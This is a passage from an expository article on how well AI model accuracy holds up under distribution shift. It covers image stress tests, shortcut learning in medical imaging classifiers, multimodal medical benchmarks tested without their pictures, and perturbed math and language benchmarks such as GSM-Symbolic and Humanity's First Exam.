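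A model that memorises wrong labels has to use details unrelated to the correct answer, and a shift in the data can change many of those details at once. Suppose a linear classifier gives a picture a score of 1, and any score above 0 is correct. The classifier also uses irrelevant features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each one by 0.5 in the harmful direction. Ten of these features lower the score to 0.5, but a hundred lower it to −4. Sanyal and colleagues proved that the chance of an error grows with the number of irrelevant features in this way. In their experiments, when some labels were wrong, more training data increased ordinary accuracy but reduced accuracy under shift.

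A corruption rate of 50% is far above the 5.83% of wrong labels that Northcutt and colleagues found in the ImageNet validation images, so this is a weak reason to expect a reversal on the standard benchmarks. It matters more for a company that trains on carelessly labelled data until its model fits every label.

High accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model can tell that an input belongs to none of its classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that this ability improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50. Above that level, the ability declined very slightly as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08).

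### Corrupted pictures and unusual poses

ImageNet-C and ObjectNet are widely used stress tests, which change inputs in a chosen way to check a specific property. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as blur, pixelation and simulated snow to the ImageNet validation images, at five levels of severity. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of household objects in varied settings and positions, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

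D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, ran both tests on ResNet-50 and on BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million other images. The table gives results for the corruptions at their highest severity, averaged over repeated training runs. The spread is the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

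| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Spread | BiT | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

BiT's 10-point lead on ordinary pictures grows to 26 points on ObjectNet and 42 under motion blur. As with accuracy on the line, the model with the better ordinary score also does better under every shift. But even BiT gets about half of the ObjectNet pictures wrong, and someone who saw only its ordinary score of 86.2% would badly overestimate its performance on blurred photographs.

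Adversarial training does not help with every corruption. Researchers often report ImageNet-C errors relative to those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, which count as 100. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021) notes that an adversarially trained network has a relative error above 100 on the contrast corruption, so it does worse than AlexNet there.

ImageNet-C also applies one corruption at a time, while images from a camera in a moving car may have both fog and motion blur. If the effects were independent, a model that keeps 90% accuracy under one and 80% under the other would keep 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% under both. Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, note that corruptions often interact, so a model can pass each test separately and fail the combination. Their software learns from tests of single corruptions and pairs to predict the results for three or four at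 once. It estimated overall robustness to within 7% and ran the model 60–80% fewer times than full testing.

### The same score from different models

D'Amour and colleagues repeated each training run to see how much a network's behaviour depends on chance. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also ran the last stage of BiT's training 30 times from the same starting network, changing only the seed and how the new weights were initialised.

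The 50 ResNet-50 networks scored almost the same on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated pictures the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so two networks could easily differ by 5. A network's accuracy on the ordinary test did not clearly predict its accuracy on the corrupted pictures. Any two networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

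D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. One of these models might use the right cues, but its test score would not distinguish it from the others. With shortcuts such as the bow ties on cats, by contrast, using the wrong cue improves the test score.

They illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Values of β = 0.5 and D = 5 give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 10, so the two epidemics can't be told apart from early case counts. But the first peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%.

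The effect was larger in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from scratch, then trained each copy 20 separate times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the test. They then measured how closely each model's choices followed the share of women in different occupations, using sentences whose wording already settled the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to test accuracy, so a model's score gave little indication of how strongly it followed the stereotype.

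These findings are compatible with accuracy on the line, which describes models whose ordinary accuracy varies widely. The line is of little use for distinguishing models with nearly identical scores. Image classifiers also differ much less between seeds than between designs. On ObjectNet, the spread across seeds is at most 0.5 points, while ResNet-50 and BiT differ by 26 points. Underspecification matters most for properties that the ordinary test hardly measures, such as the use of gender stereotypes.

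A single stress test is not enough, because the results of different stress tests were often only weakly correlated. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) warns that even a strong correlation between two tests can arise just because both track ordinary accuracy, so it controls for accuracy before comparing them. D'Amour and colleagues recommend building tests around the needs of each application, treating a stress-test result as a fact about one trained model, and using several random seeds to compare designs.

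### Test sets made from a model's mistakes

Another way to build a hard test is to keep the pictures that existing models get wrong. ImageNet-A, which Basart describes, is a collection of natural photographs that classifiers should be able to label correctly but often don't. Such collections help reveal blind spots. In one of Basart's examples, a network confidently mislabels a picture as "banana" but labels it correctly once the colours have changed.

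Test sets made from one model's mistakes are much less suitable for ranking models. Suppose that models A and B each label 90% of photographs correctly and make unrelated mistakes. On a test set made from A's mistakes, A scores 0% by construction and B scores about 90%. A test set made from B's mistakes would reverse the ranking. Real models share many mistakes, so B would score below 90%, but its score would then depend partly on how closely it resembles A.

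D'Amour and colleagues analysed an extreme version of this in simple networks with equal ordinary error. A small shift chosen to harm one network roughly tripled its error but barely affected another, independently drawn network. Robust accuracy measurements avoid this bias against the targeted network when researchers search for errors in each model separately.

A test set is fairer if its difficulty is chosen without looking at any model's answers. Recht and colleagues used workers' votes to choose the pictures for their three ImageNet test sets. Average accuracy differed by 14 points across the three, but on each set the new scores closely followed a straight line when plotted against the original ones.

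## Medical image models outside their test sets

A medical image classifier is useful if it diagnoses new patients correctly, often at hospitals that contributed no training data. The distribution shifts between hospitals are not designed by researchers, and errors can harm patients. But two hospitals usually differ in many ways at once, so the cause of a failure is hard to isolate.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

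Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained models on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They held back a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for an internal test, on new patients from the training hospitals. For an external test, they used X-rays from the third system, Indiana University, which were not used in training.

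They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading because only 1% of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 99% accurate.

| Trained on | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC, Indiana |
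|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on X-rays from a single hospital did clearly worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Their lower scores at Indiana could be due to chance, since Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had the best internal score, 0.931, but its score fell significantly, to 0.815, at Indiana.

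In the bottom row of the table, the network scored 0.931 on the pooled patients, but only 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients who made up the pool. Its Indiana score was slightly higher than either of these, so the network had not lost much skill by moving to Indiana. The 0.931 did not measure how well it could detect pneumonia among the patients of a single hospital.

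Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH. At those rates, about 91.5% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 79.8% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Its AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia X-ray and one without, in which it ranks the pneumonia X-ray higher, counting ties as half. It ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which happens 0.915 × 0.798 = 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated it on the actual test set and got 0.861.

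To use this shortcut, a network has to identify where an X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The network relied partly on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left or right, but the marker wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

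Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each test so that the network caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. It then raised false alarms for 29% of the patients without pneumonia on the pooled test and 77% of those at Indiana.

### Isolating the cause

These comparisons don't prove that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, because the patients and labels also differed. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's were all from outpatients. At Mount Sinai, a program labelled an X-ray positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

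Zech and colleagues therefore built five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from the two training hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and the groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
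| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the rates moved apart, the internal score clearly rose, while the Indiana score tended to fall. The size of that fall is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases, but the higher internal scores brought no improvement there. Someone choosing among these five networks by internal score would pick the one that did worst in Indiana.

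Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. One network correctly identified whether each portable X-ray in the test came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. The researchers later found that the emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

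Another way to test a suspected cause is to stop the model from using it. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered the patient from the front or the back, in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*. This classifier did better at outside hospitals than a standard model.

### COVID-19 classifiers

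Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could accurately detect the disease on chest X-rays. The training data often combined positive images from one source with negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this arrangement with 408 positive X-rays from a collection of figures in scientific publications and other online images, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH.

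The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also persisted when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs do not fully explain it.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked in three ways for the cues that the networks used to make predictions. The first was saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.

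Next, they trained image generators to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and vice versa. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the picture. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn X-rays the opposite label, so the generators had changed most of the features the classifiers relied on.

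Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These edits are the best causal evidence in the study because each changes a single detail, although the published figures come from only a few images.

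Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021) reports that a team audited hundreds of networks and found that better data improved performance much more than a new network design. Using data from similar sources did not fully solve the problem, since networks trained on Spanish X-rays, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did well on internal tests and poorly on a second dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

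A network can also score well at a new hospital by using the wrong cues. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex at outside hospitals as well. If more men than women have the disease at both places, a network can use sex to improve its score without detecting any sign of illness. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital where the test images include treated patients, but miss untreated patients arriving at an emergency department. External testing exposes cues that change between hospitals, but not those that result from common medical practice.

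The COVID-19 networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, reached patients in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses there had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures away for assessment, which could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The classifier was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

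Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Its developers had designed it to reject poor-quality pictures, because blur or dark areas might hide signs of disease. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Clinics told patients whose pictures were rejected to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

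An accuracy figure that covers only the accepted pictures leaves out the patients whose pictures were rejected. If a system rejects 21 of 100 patients' pictures and is right about 90% of the rest, about 71 patients leave with a correct result. Rejecting an unclear picture is still safer than guessing. The burden on the patient depends on what happens after a rejection, and the team changed that during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected pictures alongside medical records, so a rejection no longer automatically meant that the patient had to travel.

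The classifier itself performed well on new patients. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system was 94.7% accurate, and the specialists who checked its pictures were 93.5% accurate. The system caught 91.4% of cases and the specialists caught 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The difficulties in the field study therefore came mostly from picture quality and the organisation of care. Google has since announced a partnership to support about a million AI-assisted screenings in Thailand over ten years.

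### Medical questions without the pictures

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research tested six large multimodal models on multiple-choice cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. The cases combine a picture with a description of the patient. When the researchers removed the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM cases but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA cases.

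The JAMA score is poor evidence that GPT-5 can read medical images, since clinicians who reviewed the cases judged that most were solvable from the text. GPT-5 may still use the images, and using a patient's history is good medicine.

A harder test used 175 New England Journal questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. Gu and colleagues also shuffled the options.

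| Model | With picture | With picture, reordered | Without picture | Without picture, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 70.3% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 64.0% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 46.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o scored below chance without the picture because it usually refused to answer, as a careful doctor would. The other models guessed and scored well above chance. Some of the questions may have been in their training data, since many are publicly available. The wrong options also helped them guess. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture dropped to 20%, which is chance with five options. Its accuracy with the picture rose to 90.9%.

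Gu and colleagues conclude that leading models change their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, but the reordering results only weakly support this. Without the picture, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right after reordering. With the picture, three models improved by a few questions, one got worse and GPT-4o barely changed.

Their picture-swapping test is more informative because it checks sensitivity, the half of the working definition that robust accuracy doesn't measure. For 40 questions, they replaced the picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the originals and 51.7% after the swap. The second score is still far above chance, so the model was using the pictures, but it often failed to change its answer when the diagnosis changed. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new pictures may also have been harder to read.

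OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models, but the benchmarks have the same weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a small text-only model, trained on questions and answers with the pictures removed, beat human radiologists and every leading multimodal model on held-out questions about chest X-rays.

*MIRAGE* also found that leading models' accuracy without pictures was always larger than the amount pictures added. This comparison can understate how much pictures help, because accuracy without pictures includes lucky guesses. On the 175 questions above, GPT-5 scored 37.7% without pictures and gained 28.6 points with them. Guessing accounts for 20 of the 37.7 points, which leaves 17.7 points from text cues, less than the pictures added.

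### Trials and external tests

Medical image models have performed well in several recent evaluations on new patients. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that a model for detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans reached an AUC of 0.89 in an external test across several countries. *Real-World Study* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a study in which an algorithm helped radiologists detect more brain aneurysms in practice. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that Google's mammography system caught more cancers than the first human reader when tested in clinics, as it had on past records.

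The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI support. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the mammograms first, then two radiologists read those with a high score and one read the rest. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that the radiologists could see the software's findings.

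In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance and that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), though that difference could be due to chance.

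Random assignment makes MASAI good evidence that the new procedure caused the extra detections. The trial does not separate the software's contribution from the radiologists', or identify the cues the software uses. The effect on patients matters more than either of these to a screening programme deciding whether to adopt the procedure.

Interval cancers are also a useful check on the software because they include cancers that radiologists missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. The upgrade helped the software flag more of the cancers that radiologists had already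 found, but not more of those that appeared later.

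## Reworded and altered questions for language models

GPT-5's success on medical questions without their pictures has a precedent in older research on language. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier could often give the right answer after reading only the second sentence. The people who wrote the sentences had habits that gave the answer away, such as using "nobody" or "never" in contradictions. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test made of sentence pairs that share their words but in which the first sentence does not always imply the second. For example, "The lawyer was paid by the doctor" does not imply that the lawyer paid the doctor. Models that did well on the ordinary test often labelled pairs like this one as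 implications.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters for both weaknesses. Among models that were at least 85% accurate on the ordinary test, the best scored 98.9% on the part of HANS that rearranges words, as in the lawyer example. In the other two parts, the second sentence is an unbroken piece of the first, as in "The banker near the judge laughed" and "The judge laughed". The best scores there were 70% and 71%, where guessing gives 50%. On SNLI-hard, which contains only pairs that a classifier gets wrong when given just the second sentence, the best model scored 85.5%, 6.6 points below its ordinary score. Training on a higher-quality dataset helped one model avoid breaking down on any part of HANS, although it was only 78.3% accurate on its own ordinary test.

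CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests one skill at a time, much as programmers test the parts of a program. Some of its tests change the input in ways that should not affect the answer, and others in ways that should. Gupta and colleagues applied 53 CheckList tests to models that decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but none scored above 95% on even half of the CheckList tests. Larger models did better, up to a point.

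In 2020, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, which are small groups of nearly identical examples with different right answers. A model gets credit only if it answers every example in a group correctly. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did much better on the original examples than on whole groups. Its group scores were well above the 2020 results on four datasets, but they were high only for film reviews. All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the scores are more dated than the method of scoring whole groups.

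### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school-level word problems, became a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Because the problems are public, a model may have seen them in training, which is called contamination. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of similar problems, GSM1k, and retested models on it. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), they attributed part of the drop in accuracy to memorisation. Makers of newer tests often keep most of their questions private.

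For GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new versions, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a separate test, accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added a single clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer.

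The first of these results has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models. Their analysis gives each of the 100 problems its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem do not count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. About one in 20 would do so by chance at the usual threshold, so some of the drops are probably real. With only 100 original problems, the comparison could also miss a drop of a few points.

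The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. A question with the numbers 5 and 40 scores 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3, and one with 8 and 400 scores 0.9 + 2.6 = 3.5. After they adjusted for this difference, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

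The remaining drops seem to have several causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests calculation errors. Gemma-2B's disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt began by listing the given quantities, so the model may have mixed up which number belonged to which quantity. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. They argue that arithmetic errors should not count as failures of reasoning, which seems fair, since people also make more of these errors with larger numbers.

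### Thousands of variants of the same problems

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, but Golsefid's study from August 2026 includes something similar. It alters the same 100 problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the candidates and left 4,473 variants. Six of the alterations keep the right answer the same, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable. The table gives accuracy for the first six, with more weight on variants whose text changed more. All four models date from 2024 or 2025.

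| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding with inessential detail | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
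| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost less than 3 points under every change except conflicting instructions. Irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points but barely affected the other three models. The 65% drop in GSM-Symbolic is therefore a poor guide even to the better models of 2025, though the two studies used differently worded prompts and their numbers aren't directly comparable.

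The unanswerable problems test sensitivity, because the right response changes from a number to a refusal or a warning. The models flagged 92–95% of the problems that lacked essential information. They did far worse on impossible premises, such as a story in which someone eats nine of her six apples. Three of the models flagged these only 7–8% of the time and in most other cases went on calculating. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, flagged them 47% of the time.

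Golsefid's prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but the models still pointed out missing information when given the same prompt. A concern about the grading is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4o mini graded these answers and was also one of the four models tested.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and other Google researchers, gave 18 current models a harder test of 544 elementary prompts. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a "seed" prompt and three variants that call for the same skill. About 58% of the prompts include a picture. In one family, each picture shows words in coloured letters. One prompt asks for the colour of the second letter of each word, another for the third letter, and another for the vowels.

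Every model answered every prompt six times. The strictest score is the chance that 16 attempts, four at each prompt in a family, would all succeed. For a prompt with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. The formula gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, so one wrong answer among the 24 lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

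The last column of the table shows what the strict score would be if every attempt failed independently, which is the single-attempt accuracy raised to the 16th power.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at a prompt, all correct | 16 attempts in a family, all correct | 16 attempts, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
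| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | under 1% |

The top five models succeed on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and their strict scores average 85.8%. If errors were independent, 97% accuracy would give a strict score of only 0.97^16 = 61%. The models do better because their errors cluster. A model that always fails the same few prompts fails only the families that contain them, while the same number of errors scattered at random would make it fail many more families.

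Nearly all of the clustering of errors is within single prompts. The top five models answer a prompt correctly four times out of four in 95.5% of cases, compared with 88.5% (0.97^4) if errors were independent. If the four prompts in a family failed independently, the strict score would be 83% (0.955^4), close to the actual 85.8%. So a model that fails one prompt is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the related ones. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which fails about a dozen of the 544 prompts almost every time and gets nearly all the others right almost every time, so asking it again would rarely help.

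This pattern looks more like inconsistent performance than a missing skill, because the model solves other prompts that need the same skill. But some variants may be harder than their makers realised. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounts for 78 failed attempts, and the other three prompts account for 11 in total. The models that failed it came from three companies, so the cause probably lies partly in the prompt.

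Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that models had failed, so the percentages also do not show how often models fail at simple everyday questions. A seed qualified only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven did. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable system. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the selection did not target them. However, these newer models may share weaknesses with the older ones.

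As a human baseline, four people answered each seed prompt using only pen and paper. A seed stayed in the benchmark only if at least three of the four got it right. People were right 80.3% of the time before this filter and 90.8% of the time on the seeds in the final benchmark. Twelve of the 18 models have a single-attempt accuracy above 90.8%, even though the filter favoured people. People did not answer whole families repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

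People and models also find different tasks hard. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always solve, and found counting objects and reading text in pictures easy. Visual errors account for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time reduces them much less than it reduces errors on text tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

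In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to the changed detail in the prompt. These are failures of sensitivity, like those involving impossible premises in Golsefid's study. The percentage is approximate because another language model categorized the errors.

### Telling robust from brittle answers by internal signals

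Running every question in many versions takes a lot of compute. Recognising a brittle answer from what happens inside the model while it produces the answer would take less. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition to develop methods for doing this. It uses problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change.

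To create the altered problems, mathematicians write each solution as a short program with some of the numbers left open. In one geometry problem, the lengths of a triangle's three sides become inputs, so the organisers can generate new triangles and compute the right answers. The competition has 180 problems, of which half are new. The proposal includes examples of how far accuracy can fall on a single problem:

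| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | New names for variables or other items | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edit that keeps the answer | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Expert edit that makes the problem unsolvable | 100% | 10% |

The organisers picked these cases to show that their changes can mislead strong models, so the table doesn't show how large a typical drop is. The percentages are round, so each is probably based on about ten attempts. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from six correct answers to three, which could easily be chance. The fall from 100% to 10% is too large to be chance, and it resembles the poor results on the school problems with impossible premises.

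Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods for predicting robustness on an open model with 8 billion parameters, in a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. A classifier that reads the model's internal values at the end of the question was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A method that uses signs of the model's confidence while it reasons was right 69% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. The second result is more promising, but it comes from a small sample and one model.

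The proposal scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop on 11 December.

### Robustness and mastery

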